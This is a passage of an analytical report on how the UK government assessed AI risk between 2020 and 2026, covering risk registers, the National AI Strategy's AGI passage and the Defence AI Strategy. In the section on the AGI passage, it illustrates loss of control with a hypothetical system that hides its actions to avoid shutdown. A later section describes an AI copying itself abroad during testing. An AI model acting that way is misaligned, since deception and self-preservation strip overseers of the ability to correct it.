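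Simon Beard, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, traced the assessment's problems to the word "security". The assessment covered only the immediate future, treated risks as events from outside, and gave a lot of attention to attacks but very little to systemic risks. Because it was classified, it also did not receive the peer review he would expect for his own work.

Cave's proposal deals well with AI that gradually weakens many systems at once. It is less suited to loss of control, which is a fairly specific event with a specific cause. If officials file loss of control under "collapse of infrastructure", they may again overlook its cause. They probably need to plan for risks by cause as well as using Cave's approach.

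The committee was unusually well placed to understand this evidence because its members included Lord Rees, a co-founder of Beard's centre, and Lord Clement-Jones, who criticised the Integrated Review's treatment of AI ethics. They also held two private conversations with the ministers responsible and suggested changes to the assessment. People who took extreme technological risk seriously therefore had access to government well before ChatGPT, which is some evidence for the view that the period prepared the ground for 2023. That access came through Parliament and emergency planning, and had little to do with the Integrated Review's case for technological advantage.

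In its report of 3 December 2021, the House of Lords committee concluded that the two-year limit led officials to underrate unlikely and slow-building risks, and that the grid of likelihood and impact could give "a false sense of confidence". Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the committee that "if you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The head of the secretariat defended short periods, arguing that uncertainty grows over longer ones. That is true, but leaving out a risk because its date is uncertain amounts to treating the risk as zero.

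Several of the recommendations would have helped the AI scenario. The committee asked for:

- a five-year horizon, with a further assessment over fifteen years for unlikely, slow-building or hard-to-date risks
- more frequent reviews of risks that change quickly
- several scenarios for a risk that could take different forms
- a second grid that plots impact against vulnerability, so that a risk could rank highly without a reliable estimate of its likelihood.

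It also recommended that officials sort risks by how much they know about them, using a scheme by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn. His "Pandora's box" class is for risks whose likelihood and impact are both uncertain and whose damage would be irreversible and widespread. Officials could put loss of control over AI in this class without making up a probability for it.

The committee also reported a gap that bears directly on AI. The government was setting up a unit to scan for emerging technologies, as part of its push for scientific advantage, but had no plans to use its findings in the national risk assessment.

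### The government's reply

The UK government published its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 17 March 2022, three months before the Defence AI Strategy. Ministers agreed with much of the criticism. They said they would use several scenarios where this reduced uncertainty, update risks continuously, and look up to five years ahead where they could. They kept the two-year limit for attacks because they judged the uncertainty beyond that "unacceptably high". They promised Renn's risk classes "due consideration" and did not respond to the request for a fifteen-year assessment.

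Using the invented figures above, extending the assessment period from two years to five raises the chance of the AI scenario from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 760. The longer period captures more of the danger, but most of it lies in later years.

The UK government also decided to treat "chronic" risks, which build up or persist over time, separately from "acute" risks, which arrive as emergencies, using a different method. Its science office would study how long-term trends, such as an ageing population, climate change and the use of digital technology, might interact with the listed risks or create new ones. The government's reply does not mention AI.

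### The Resilience Framework

In December 2022 the government published the Resilience Framework, the strategy that the Integrated Review had promised under a slightly different name. It was mostly about organisation. Security World Market's *UK to raise security resilience with new National Risk Register* summed it up as strengthening the structures that Britain uses to prepare for emergencies. The government created a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office, promised Parliament a yearly statement on risk, and planned a training academy. It did not create the independent office that the Lords had wanted, with a chief risk officer who could audit departments.

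These changes could make departments better at preparing for risks they had already identified, but gave nobody a new duty to look for unfamiliar ones. A stronger centre might still have helped with a danger like AI, which crosses departmental boundaries, but only after an official had listed it as a risk.

### AI becomes a chronic risk

The next public register came out on 3 August 2023, after ministers had announced a taskforce and a summit on AI safety. *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, by CLTR, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, counted 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020, and noted that many had previously appeared only in the classified assessment. AI was not one of the 89, but Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* (2023) reported that officials had highlighted AI systems separately as a chronic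 risk, alongside climate change, organised crime and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs.

Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, described all four as "dropped". That is fair for organised crime and drug resistance, which officials had scored in 2020, but misleading for AI, which they had never scored. AI had moved up slightly, from a background trend to a named risk.

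Officials named modest harms from AI. The BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK* reports their warning that advances in AI could lead to harmful misinformation and disinformation, or reduce the country's economic competitiveness. The second harm brings competition framing into a risk register, because it counts the possibility that Britain might do badly out of AI as one of the technology's dangers. The UK government's *Foreword* (2023) to the register says AI brings "opportunities, but also a number of risks".

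The chronic label suits some of these harms, such as disinformation, which damages public life over years without a clear point at which it becomes an emergency. Loss of control has no obvious place in a system that sorts risks into slow and sudden, because the capability may build up slowly while the event itself takes days.

In July 2025 the UK government published a separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), the first British assessment made specifically for medium- and long-term risks. It came more than four years after the government promised in the Integrated Review to look again at its method for assessing risks. The analysis covers 26 risks under seven themes, one of which is technology and cybersecurity. MLex's *UK data, AI, finance sectors face heightened ‘chronic risks,’ government report says* (2025) highlighted AI-enabled cybercrime, a form of misuse, among the threats in the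 analysis.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to including them. In his answer, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the chronic risks analysis also covers it. He said that loss-of-control scenarios are in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

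Officials therefore now consider loss of control worth recording as a risk, a considerable change from December 2020. A specialist register may also suit it better, since the people who keep it presumably understand the technology. But hospitals, councils and businesses plan from the national register, and Jarvis's answer gave them no reason to expect the scenario there.

The Government Office for Science has been using the approach that the Lords recommended for hard-to-predict risks. It drew up a set of AI scenarios in 2023 and replaced them with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) described the new scenarios as ranging from slow progress to a take-off that brings growth, lost jobs and "severe risks". Officials can test a policy against all five without deciding which is most likely. But the document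 carries a notice that it is not a statement of policy, and it makes no department responsible for preparing for the worst of the scenarios.

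## The National AI Strategy of September 2021 and its passage on artificial general intelligence

Emergency planners had no entry for AI in their 2020 register, but the National AI Strategy of September 2021 discussed AGI. Two civil departments that shared the Office for AI wrote the strategy: the business department and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). If a security framing led officials to focus on rivals rather than accidents, one would expect a plan from civil departments to read differently.

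The National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, contains little about artificial general intelligence. The UK Government called it a ten-year plan "to make Britain a global AI superpower", though it also wrote that Britain already was one. The plan's three pillars are investing in the people, data, computing power and finance that AI developers need; spreading AI to every industry and region; and governing AI in a way that protects the public and encourages innovation. The government wanted Britain to have "the most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance in the world". Its motive was largely competitive. The digital secretary, Nadine Dorries, wrote in her foreword that other countries were racing to transform their own economies.

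### The words on AGI

The government discussed AGI in two places in the strategy. In the introduction it began sceptically, noting that AGI had been predicted to be "about 20 years away" for decades and conceding that it "may seem like a science fiction concept". But it also said that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". It promised to "take seriously the possibility of AGI" and to "actively direct the technology in a peaceful, human-aligned direction", though it would still focus first on systems that already existed.

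The fuller passage comes at the end of the governance pillar, starting on page 60 of the UK Government's PDF. There the government wrote that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, and that nobody could foresee how such a system would change Britain and the world. It then turned to present dangers such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure. It wanted Britain to be safe from "bad actors using AI" and from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself".

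The strategy's passage on unsafe future versions of AI goes beyond anything in the Integrated Review of six months earlier, because it recognises that AI could be dangerous even without an enemy. The government also used the phrase "the future of humanity" about choices in AI development, a phrase the review had used only for climate change and the loss of species.

The government did not define "non-aligned", but the footnotes indicate its meaning. They cite *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a 2016 magazine article, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". In this literature, an AI system is aligned if it pursues what people actually want. Russell worries that engineers will give a machine a fixed objective that leaves out something important.

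Suppose an electricity grid operator tells a very capable system to keep running costs as low as possible. The system works out that the cheapest option is to stop supplying remote villages. It also works out that the operator would switch it off on discovering this, and that it could then no longer reduce costs. It therefore has a reason to hide its actions, although nobody gave it a wish to survive or deceive. A simple program could make the same mistake, but an engineer would notice and correct it. The fear is that a non-aligned AGI could prevent the correction, which would be a loss of control.

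That argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious. The government made this slightly less clear when it wrote that AI could disrupt the world "long before any system 'wakes up'". It also cited an odd source for its promise of a "human-aligned direction", a paper by the intelligence agency GCHQ on the ethics of AI in its own work. An agency can use AI lawfully and fairly without knowing how to make a far more capable system follow its operators' intentions. Officials may have been using "aligned" to describe both machines that do what people want and an AI industry that respects democratic values.

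### The actions attached

The government made several promises in the passage, in the list of actions after it and in a summary at the front of the strategy. The table lists those related to long-term risk.

| Commitment | Who was to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Assess long-term AI safety and risks accurately, including by evaluating technical expertise in government | Office for AI, coordinating other departments | None |
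| Monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly | No named body | None |
| Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning to make government more aware of AI safety | No named body | 6 to 12 months, so by September 2022 |
| Learn how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks | Government with "national security, defence, and leading researchers" | 12 months and beyond |
| Consider narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue | Central government and the "national security apparatus" | None |
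| Review the approach to emerging technologies | Authors of the planned National Resilience Strategy | None |

Security and defence bodies were therefore partners from the start, although the government did not name them. Only the horizon scanning had a firm deadline, and it appears in the summary but not in the list of actions.

The wording of the commitment on catastrophic risk also varied. In the list of actions, the aim was to understand "how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". In the summary, it was to understand which public sector actions "can safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". Because the second version included advancing AI, an official whose job was to promote AI could claim to be working towards it.

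The strategy set no budget for any of these commitments. The many figures elsewhere in it, including £2.3 billion invested in AI since 2014, of which £250 million was for AI in the health service, were sums the government had already announced. The Treasury's next Spending Review was also a month away. The lack of a budget in September 2021 therefore proves little, and whether the commitments had one a year later is more informative.

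### What happened by the end of 2022

In *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the government's short statement to Parliament on the day the strategy was published, Dorries (2021) described its three pillars and promised a plan to track progress, but did not mention AGI or long-term risk.

In March 2022 the UK government said that a new team in the Government Office for Science would provide horizon scanning on emerging technology. This is the nearest public match for the promised function, but the team was meant to support the new office for science and technology strategy. It covered technology in general, and its description does not mention AI safety. The National Resilience Strategy, later renamed the Resilience Framework, was not published until nine months later.

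In May 2022, Lord Parkinson, a DCMS minister, gave peers a long account of progress. He covered scholarships, data trusts, public confidence, regulation and the coming defence strategy, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022), but did not mention AGI or the long-term assessment.

The UK Government published the plan that Dorries had promised, the AI Action Plan, on 18 July 2022. It covered dozens of projects, down to an update of the map that the Rural Payments Agency uses to identify crops from satellite data. By then, other parts of the strategy had funding, including £117 million for training doctoral researchers and £8.5 million for research on AI ethics and regulation. The plan contains nothing on AGI, horizon scanning for AI safety or catastrophic risk, either as completed work or as work for the next twelve months.

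The government listed the Defence AI Strategy, then a month old, among its achievements under the pillar on spreading AI through the economy. It described the strategy mainly in terms of adoption and work with industry. The Ministry of Defence had written about existential risk in that strategy, but the ministers responsible for the national plan did not take up the subject.

DCMS's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), published on the same day, set out the government's first proposals for regulating AI. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, would each apply six broad principles in their own field, at first without new law. They would regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". To avoid holding back innovation, they would concentrate on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

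The word "hypothetical" is hard to reconcile with the AGI passage of ten months earlier, because AGI was still hypothetical in 2022, but the two do not quite contradict each other. A medicines regulator can do little about AGI, and the Office for AI could have been studying it separately. Judging risk by use also made sense for most of the AI then on sale, since the same image-recognition program does far more harm when it misreads a cancer scan than when it mislabels a holiday photograph.

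But regulation by use works poorly for a system that is dangerous before anyone uses it. In the scenario from the previous section, an AI system copies itself onto computers abroad while its developer is still testing it. It has no customers in banking or health yet, so regulators in those fields have no obvious reason to get involved. DCMS said that the principles could apply to anyone involved in an AI system's life, including developers, and its list of possible gaps in the law included the need to encourage developers to "prioritise safety and robustness". Even so, a regulator would first have had to decide that it was responsible for managing the risk.

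Officials knew of GPT-3 and its competitors, and worried that such models might leak private data, produce harmful text or repeat biases. In their worked example, a start-up wants to use a language model to give legal, financial and perhaps medical advice, but holds back because it cannot tell what complying with the rules would cost. The framework is meant to give the company enough certainty to go ahead.

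Near the end of the paper, DCMS wrote that its approach would "require consideration of how to ensure" effective horizon scanning for immediate and long-term risks. The strategy's deadline was two months away. DCMS may have meant a separate function for regulators, but the sentence does not suggest that a team was already working on AI safety.

In October 2022 an MP asked about plans to make AI safer for use in industry. The business minister Nusrat Ghani replied on 1 November, referring only to the July proposals. The question was narrow, so her answer is weak evidence. In February 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, another minister, Paul Scully, still said the government would focus on "real risks arising from the use of AI".

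Later evidence makes it unlikely that much was happening out of public view, at least in the civil departments. According to the head of the new AI taskforce, quoted in a 2023 UK Government progress report, the department then responsible for AI had about 1,500 civil servants when he arrived that June. Only one was a researcher with experience of frontier AI, and he had joined in April. Either the government had not carried out the promised evaluation of technical expertise, or it had not acted on the result. *AI Governance Update*, from the law firm Bristows, noted that in November 2023 the government was still setting up a central team to monitor AI risks.

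Other bodies, particularly GCHQ and the defence laboratories, may have had expertise, and officials might have secretly carried out the commitment to work with security bodies. But the Office for AI, which was supposed to coordinate the assessment, was a civil unit that published a great deal about its other work.

### Recognition, or a sentence without a budget

The passage can reasonably be called an early official recognition of the risk. Two cabinet ministers put their names to the strategy fourteen months before ChatGPT, when they were under little public pressure to mention AGI. The officials who drafted it knew the relevant literature and distinguished unsafe technology from hostile users. They also assigned a named unit to assess the risk. Officials elsewhere in government could then cite agreed policy when writing about AGI, which may have made it easier for the Ministry of Defence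 to mention existential risk nine months later.

In December 2025 the minister Baroness Lloyd used almost the same wording as the 2021 strategy, writing that the possibility of AGI and of still more capable systems "must be taken seriously". By then the government had the AI Security Institute to gather evidence on the subject, whereas no such body existed in 2022.

Judging by what followed, the view that the AGI passage was a statement without funding is the stronger of the two for the period up to the end of 2022. Other parts of the strategy received money, but this one did not. The only deadline passed without any public sign of the horizon-scanning team. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a member of the Lords committee on extreme risks was still citing AGI, alongside climate change, as a danger for which risk planning was inadequate.

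If the passage was the work of a few people, that would explain both why it is so well informed and why the departments that had to carry it out showed so little interest. The think tank CLTR had published recommendations on extreme risks, including those from AI, in June 2021, and a small number of sympathetic officials may have been enough to get the subject into the strategy.

Concern about economic competition, rather than military rivalry, was enough to push AGI aside in the July 2022 proposals. They came from a civil department rather than the Ministry of Defence, and the department's main worry was that unclear or heavy rules would drive away investment and lose Britain its lead in AI.

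## The Defence AI Strategy of June 2022: the case for rapid military adoption

The Ministry of Defence's Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 developed from a single boxed page in the Defence Command Paper, published fifteen months earlier. The ministry was concerned about losing a war to an enemy with better AI, a narrower focus than that of the civil departments that wrote about AGI in 2021, which were planning for the whole economy.

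### One page in the Command Paper

In its Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence called AI essential to modernising the armed forces. It expected AI to speed up decisions, extend the reach and numbers of British forces, take people out of "dull, dirty and dangerous" jobs and save money. It wrote that future wars could be "won or lost on the speed and efficacy" of each side's AI, and concluded that Britain had to move quickly.

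The ministry offered no evidence for this claim, which officials repeated in 2022. Elsewhere in the Command Paper, it pointed to recent fighting in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, where cheap weapons had challenged expensive air defences and armour, but it did not attribute this to AI. A full-page graphic of 18 threats, from railguns to climate change, omits AI. The boxed page does mention the threat of its "unscrupulous and unprincipled use" by others.

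The same page has a line about keeping Britain at the forefront of the debate on responsible military AI. This is probably the statement that the charity UNA-UK wrongly attributed to the Integrated Review.

In the Command Paper, the ministry also said it intended to invest over £60 million across four years in a programme on future methods of testing and evaluation, which would cover AI along with novel weapons, simulations and space systems. That is about 1% of the £6.6 billion it planned to spend on research and development over the same period. Individual projects presumably had their own testing budgets, so the total share for testing was higher.

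General Sir Patrick Sanders, the head of Strategic Command, which was responsible for capabilities shared by all three services, publicly made the case for adopting AI. The Stack, a technology news site, reported his view that defending against cyber attacks, drone swarms and missiles would require help from AI. *Head of UK Strategic Command lays out new vision of military power* (Ripley, 2021) reports that he told a London arms fair that future advantage would come from machine learning and AI rather than more warships, fighter squadrons or soldiers. Payne noted that Sanders also called AI the "one ring to rule them all".

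### The argument for speed

The Defence AI Strategy argued that the UK Ministry of Defence had to adopt AI "at pace and scale" for three reasons. New sensors and weapons produce more data and faster attacks, which "compress decision times dramatically" and often require a response at machine speed. Adversaries are investing heavily in AI and, because they are more willing to take risks, will probably use it in ways that Britain would consider illegal, unethical or unsafe. The strategy also called the spread of AI "irresistible" and warned that those who fail to adapt will fall behind.

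The point about decision times is plainly right for some weapons. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second. If a ship's radar detects it 50 kilometres away, the crew has roughly half a minute to identify it, choose a response and fire. Navies accepted this long ago, and Payne cites the Royal Navy's Sea Viper anti-missile system as an older weapon with some autonomy.

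The Ministry of Defence used "speed" to mean both how fast a machine reacts and how fast the armed forces buy and field it. A missile defence system that reacts in milliseconds may still need ten years of testing. The argument about decision times also does not apply to personnel or finance software, which the ministry wanted to adopt quickly too.

The case for fielding AI quickly therefore depends on the adversaries. A rival might put a targeting system into service after two years, while Britain would test a similar one for four. British forces would be at a disadvantage for two years if the rival's system worked, but Britain would have gained by waiting if the system failed in battle because the rival tested it too little. The ministry expected its adversaries to cut corners on safety. That is a reason to hurry only if cutting corners tends to give them an advantage, and the ministry did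 not discuss whether it does.

The ministry recognised that AI presents "fundamentally different testing and assurance challenges", partly because engineers may be unable to explain a system's decisions. It described this as a significant risk "to delivering our strategic objectives", which treats the testing problem primarily as an obstacle to adoption. New systems had to be safe and robust but also arrive at the "pace of relevance", which for some algorithms meant within hours. Engineers might, for example, have to retrain a program before the next flight because an enemy changed its radio signals overnight.

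To manage the danger, the ministry chose a principle it already used for other hazardous equipment, which is that engineers reduce a risk until it is as low as reasonably practical. For a gun turret, they can estimate how many injuries a new guard would prevent and compare that with its cost. The estimate is much harder for a program that keeps learning after delivery, because the program has changed since it was last tested. The ministry acknowledged that systems might change in this way and promised to test them throughout their lives.

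### Four objectives and no single owner

The ministry wanted to become, in AI, the world's "most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for our size". Payne found these benchmarks somewhat subjective but took them as a sign of genuine ambition. The strategy has four objectives:

- make the ministry and the armed forces "AI ready"
- adopt and exploit AI at pace and scale
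- strengthen the British AI industry that serves defence and security
- shape the development of AI around the world.

The last of these has its own chapter, which also covers escalation and existential risk.

Much of the work on becoming "AI ready" was basic. The ministry admitted that its different parts kept their data separately, looked after it badly and sometimes threw it away. It planned to fix this, buy more computing power and create a career path for AI specialists, possibly with extra pay. Every senior leader would have to understand the essentials of AI, and some military operators might need a licence to use it. The ministry also wanted a culture "prepared to tolerate increased risk". In context this seems to mean the risk that a project fails, but the ministry did not distinguish that from the risk that a system hurts someone.

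The ministry stated that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". Each part of the organisation would choose its own projects, within policy set by the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a team created in 2018. A new Defence AI Centre would coordinate research and technical work. Its main functions were to champion AI, help projects grow quickly and provide shared services. It would also help write the standards for testing AI, alongside the Defence Safety Authority and others.

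A body whose job is to promote AI has a reason to set standards that its projects can meet. Whittlestone and colleagues suggested a remedy from the private sector, the "three lines" model, in which one group runs the projects and manages their risks, a second oversees the first, and a third reviews both independently. They thought the ministry should check whether its existing arrangements kept these roles separate.

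The ministry promised industry easier contracts and better access to military data and test facilities. It called British AI companies and researchers a national resource as vital "as coal and steel were in the industrial age".

The ministry reported more than 200 research programmes related to AI but gave no total for its spending on them. It did report that the US defence department had requested $800 million for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy in 2021.

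### The adversaries

The ministry said the threats it listed were "not a hypothetical future but the here and now". Its examples are less definite than that, and AI's role in most of them is uncertain.

| Threat | Example in the strategy | The part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The S-70 Okhotnik, a 25-ton stealth drone in flight tests since 2019 | Russia claims that the drone has some AI |
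| Armed groups backed by states | A boat full of explosives with which Houthi forces in Yemen badly damaged a Saudi frigate in 2017 | Perhaps none, since such craft may only follow satellite navigation to a set point |
| Cyber attacks | None | AI could find and exploit weaknesses too fast for human defenders |
| Disinformation | None | AI could help to run fake accounts and produce deepfake videos |
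| Unnamed hostile states | Camera surveillance and online monitoring of citizens | These states are "almost certainly" researching AI for planning missions and choosing targets |

The Houthi attack shows that a poor armed group can damage a modern warship with a converted fishing boat. Naval planners should take that seriously, but it is evidence about cheap remote-controlled weapons rather than AI. The ministry was concerned that the spread of AI would later make such weapons far more dangerous. That was a reasonable forecast in 2022, but it was still a forecast, as were the entries on cyber attacks and disinformation. The ministry may have had secret intelligence that supported a stronger claim.

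Every entry concerns something an enemy does on purpose. The ministry covered malfunctions and unintended escalation separately, in its chapter on global security.

The catalogue does not name China, although the ministry's introduction to it refers to "systemic competitors", the Integrated Review's term for China. The ministry did name China in a passage on competition, where it wrote that the country had greatly accelerated its AI development and become "world class in many aspects", including the training of specialists. It ranked the United States first. A later passage covers China's policy of combining civilian and military research, which meant that a British university or company working with a Chinese partner might end up helping the Chinese armed forces.

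The strategy presents China mainly as an economic and scientific rival, and takes its military examples from Russia and groups backed by Iran. This is odd for a strategy on AI, because Russia was much weaker in the field than China. The war in Ukraine, then less than four months old, may partly explain this. Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, opened his foreword with the invasion, which he said had brought back "all the horrors of industrial-age warfare".

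### Spring Storm and SPOTTER

The strategy includes short case studies of AI that the armed forces had already tried. One covers a planning tool that soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tested in May 2021 during Exercise Spring Storm, a yearly NATO exercise in Estonia. The tool relied partly on supervised learning, in which people give a program many examples with the correct answers, and the program adjusts itself until its answers match. For instance, engineers might label thousands of patches of ground by whether armoured vehicles can cross them. The program can then assess new ground, and officers can rule out impassable routes in minutes.

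The ministry reported that the tool greatly reduced planning time compared with a human team and that its results were "of equal or higher quality", but it did not publish the time saved or explain who judged the quality. It described the trial as the first use of AI on an army operation, but the trial took place during an exercise, where no enemy was trying to deceive the program or destroy the bridges on its routes. The ministry nevertheless called it one of the first steps towards "machine-speed command and control", which would demand far more of AI than helping staff officers to plan.

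SPOTTER, a Defence Intelligence project, helps analysts who have more satellite photographs than they can look at. It uses convolutional neural networks, programs that pass small filters across an image. The early filters pick out simple features such as edges, and later ones combine these into larger shapes. Analysts train a network by marking the objects they care about, such as a type of aircraft, in many images. SPOTTER can then monitor an airfield around the clock. If it counts six aircraft on Monday and two on Tuesday, an analyst knows to take a closer look. A sister project, SQUINTER, does similar work with radar images.

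The SPOTTER team built on free, published software and tried several well-known packages, including YOLO and Mask R-CNN, which Russian or Chinese intelligence officers could also download. Any British advantage would have come from the classified images, the analysts' labels and the team's own computers. This supports the ministry's emphasis on data and suggests that a lead in algorithms alone may not last long.

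Mistakes in both projects were also fairly easy to correct. A staff officer can reject a bad route, and an analyst can check a photograph. Adopting AI quickly is easy to defend for uses like these, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform in a weapon that has to fire within seconds.

### How the ministry pictured future AI

The ministry expected most of the early gains to come from using mature techniques, which it called "AI Now", in finance, personnel, logistics, maintenance and intelligence analysis. Local teams could choose these tools, and many would be ordinary commercial products. "AI Next" covered longer-term research that might give British forces a decisive edge in battle. The ministry wanted to run this research centrally, at least at first, because the technical and policy risks were higher. According to Payne, the ministry's suggestions for later AI ranged from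 automated cyber defence to planning whole operations.

A diagram near the front of the strategy shows a scale of autonomy with five steps:

1. A person operates the system.
2. The system assists the operator.
3. The system carries out set tasks that the operator starts.
4. The system acts under supervision, in specified conditions, on an action the operator has selected.
5. The system makes independent decisions within goals that people define.

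Beneath the scale, the ministry marked where different technologies apply, with "narrow AI" starting at the third step and "general AI" appearing only under the fifth. It did not define "general AI".

This arrangement combines autonomy (how much a system does without a person) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do), which can occur separately. A naval mine that explodes when a ship passes is highly autonomous but has no intelligence. GPT-3 could do many kinds of task with language, but it did nothing until someone typed a request. On the ministry's scale, GPT-3 belongs at the second step, as an assistant, where the diagram shows neither narrow nor general AI. General abilities arrived first in programs that answered questions, whereas an official who relied on the diagram would have expected them to arrive last, in machines that already acted on their own.

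Another diagram shows how military AI might develop from AI Now to AI Next along three paths. "Edge AI" runs on a device such as a drone instead of in a distant data centre. "Trustworthy AI" includes systems that can detect their own uncertainty and hand control back smoothly. The "Broad AI" path starts from narrow AI and includes machine common sense and meta-learning, in which a system gets better at learning new tasks. The ministry warned that the timing was very uncertain.

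The running text of the strategy does not mention language models or foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), or name any such system. The closest reference is in a diagram of overlapping technologies at the front, which includes "natural language processing", the general term for software that handles human language. Stanford researchers had introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021, ten months before the strategy came out.

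By June 2022, parts of the "broad AI" path already existed in early form. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, which is a kind of meta-learning, and Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which takes some common sense. Payne thought DeepMind, the London company behind Gato, was perhaps the outstanding centre of AI innovation of the previous decade, but the ministry did not mention it in the strategy.

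There are reasonable excuses for the strategy not singling out language models. They often made things up, and the ministry did not yet have a cloud service for secret data on which to run them. Payne, writing a few months later, did not single them out either when he listed the advances likely to matter, and he had high hopes for quantum computing. The omission is still significant, because the ministry was planning several years ahead and had promised to follow the leading companies closely. Language models brought the next big change in AI outside the armed forces, starting less than six months after the strategy was published.

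The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), an open letter from the defence secretary and his most senior colleagues, promises to make frontier AI models available at every level of secrecy as soon as possible and to work with the US government on access to US models. Like the 2022 strategy, it argues that Britain must adopt AI "faster than our adversaries" or lose its advantage.

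### AI as a threat, and a list for suppliers

In his foreword to the 2022 strategy, Wallace complained that AI is "all too often spoken about as a potential threat", though he accepted that it was one "in the hands of our adversaries". He invited readers to think of the AI devices in their own homes and to ask whether Britain shouldn't use the same technology to defend itself.

The comparison with household devices is weak because a weapon that misreads a radar signal may kill people, while a smart speaker that mishears a request only plays the wrong song. The ministry made much the same point in its chapter on industry, telling companies that military work might require a lower tolerance for failure than commercial work. Wallace's wording also leaves out accidents and loss of control, both of which can happen with AI in British hands.

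Other officials clearly had these dangers in mind. The same chapter says the ministry would expect responsible suppliers to "actively pursue and engage with cutting-edge research on technical AI safety". They should also follow work on interpretability, which tries to explain a network's particular answers from its inner workings, and on formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program cannot do certain things. The ministry would also expect them to disclose their systems' limitations, possible misuses and anything they were unsure of.

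In 2022 technical AI safety was a small field with few links to the arms industry, so whoever drafted this list had probably been talking to AI safety researchers. But the list had little force, because it was a set of principles for codes of conduct that the ministry still had to develop with industry and universities, and no supplier would lose a contract for ignoring it. Formal verification was also practical only for neural networks much smaller than the leading models of the time.

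The ministry also named four bodies as national experts on AI ethics and safety. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence were both at Cambridge. The others were the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). The ministry described CLTR as part of Oxford University, but *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), by CETaS and CLTR, calls it an independent think tank.

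Staff from three of these four bodies wrote the response by Whittlestone and colleagues, and had commented on parts of the draft strategy. The ministry was therefore in touch with researchers on extreme AI risk at least five months before ChatGPT came out, which supports the view that this period helped to prepare for 2023. But it mentioned them in a survey of British strengths in AI, alongside financial technology and digital marketing, and gave them no specific work.

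### What outside readers found lacking

The ministry launched the strategy at the AI Summit, an industry event at London Tech Week. techUK, the trade body for the technology industry, called it a "fantastic opportunity" for British technology companies in *Ministry of Defence publishes Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, though its members stood to gain. In its announcement to Parliament, recorded in Hansard as *Defence AI Strategy Launch* (2022), the ministry promised to "dramatically accelerate" adoption while putting robust controls on every military use of AI.

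Whittlestone and colleagues doubted that the ministry had worked out how to do both. The ministry had promised new methods of assurance but also said several times that it would apply its existing safety rules to AI. They wanted it to re-examine those rules and suggested that some uses might call for "strategic patience". They also asked it to set out in advance when the risks of AI would outweigh the benefits, because different kinds of AI need different treatment. For example, a simple statistical formula that stays fixed after training is much easier to check than a system that keeps learning in service.

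They also noticed that the ministry planned to recruit many more people who could build and use AI, but put less emphasis on hiring people who could tell whether it was safe. This fits poorly with the list for suppliers, because a company might report in good faith that it was unsure how its system would behave in fog, and the ministry would need someone who could judge how much that mattered.

Payne's 2022 study is more detached, although he had advised the British government. He was optimistic about Britain's prospects because of its researchers and alliances, but he found several weaknesses. The ministry defined AI so broadly that reform might lose focus. Its definition also used human intelligence as the standard, although AI often works quite differently. The strategy hinted at major changes in how the armed forces would fight but, in his words, "does little to spell out the details".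 Too many organisations had overlapping roles. There was little formal doctrine (written guidance on how forces fight), and the air force's main doctrine, from 2017, did not mention AI.

Payne also worried about money and reliability. The £6.6 billion for research over four years was a large increase for Britain, but the United States planned to spend about $130 billion on defence research every year. The British budget also had to cover aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and support for Ukraine. The head of the army had talked of an army with 30,000 robots. Payne pointed out that if they all ran the same software, they might share the same weakness.

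Payne's most important criticism of the strategy's argument concerns Britain's adversaries. He wrote that the war in Ukraine had revealed that Western analysts greatly exaggerated Russia's conventional strength, and that Russian forces had shown little sign of advanced computing. He described China as richer and better equipped, but facing corruption, shortages of skills and equipment, and a weakening economy. He thought analysts tend to emphasise the worst case when assessing an adversary, and he expected Britain to keep modernising whatever the evidence showed. If he was right about Russia and China, the ministry had more time to test its systems than the strategy implied.

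## The Defence AI Strategy of June 2022: existential risk, escalation and nuclear control

In most of the Defence AI Strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence worried about moving too slowly. In chapter five, on shaping AI around the world, it worried about wars that start by mistake, new weapons of mass destruction and "extreme and even existential risks which may arise". No other wording in the defence documents better supports the view that this period prepared the ground for 2023.

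### The existential-risk sentence

The phrase appears in a part of the chapter about future security policy, and again in the executive summary. In both places, the ministry's main promise is to "maintain a broad perspective on implications and threats", which includes considering existential risks. The ministry added that it should adapt its risk management methods to the uncertainty. This was useful, since the national risk assessment had left AI out partly because it required an estimate of likelihood that nobody could supply.

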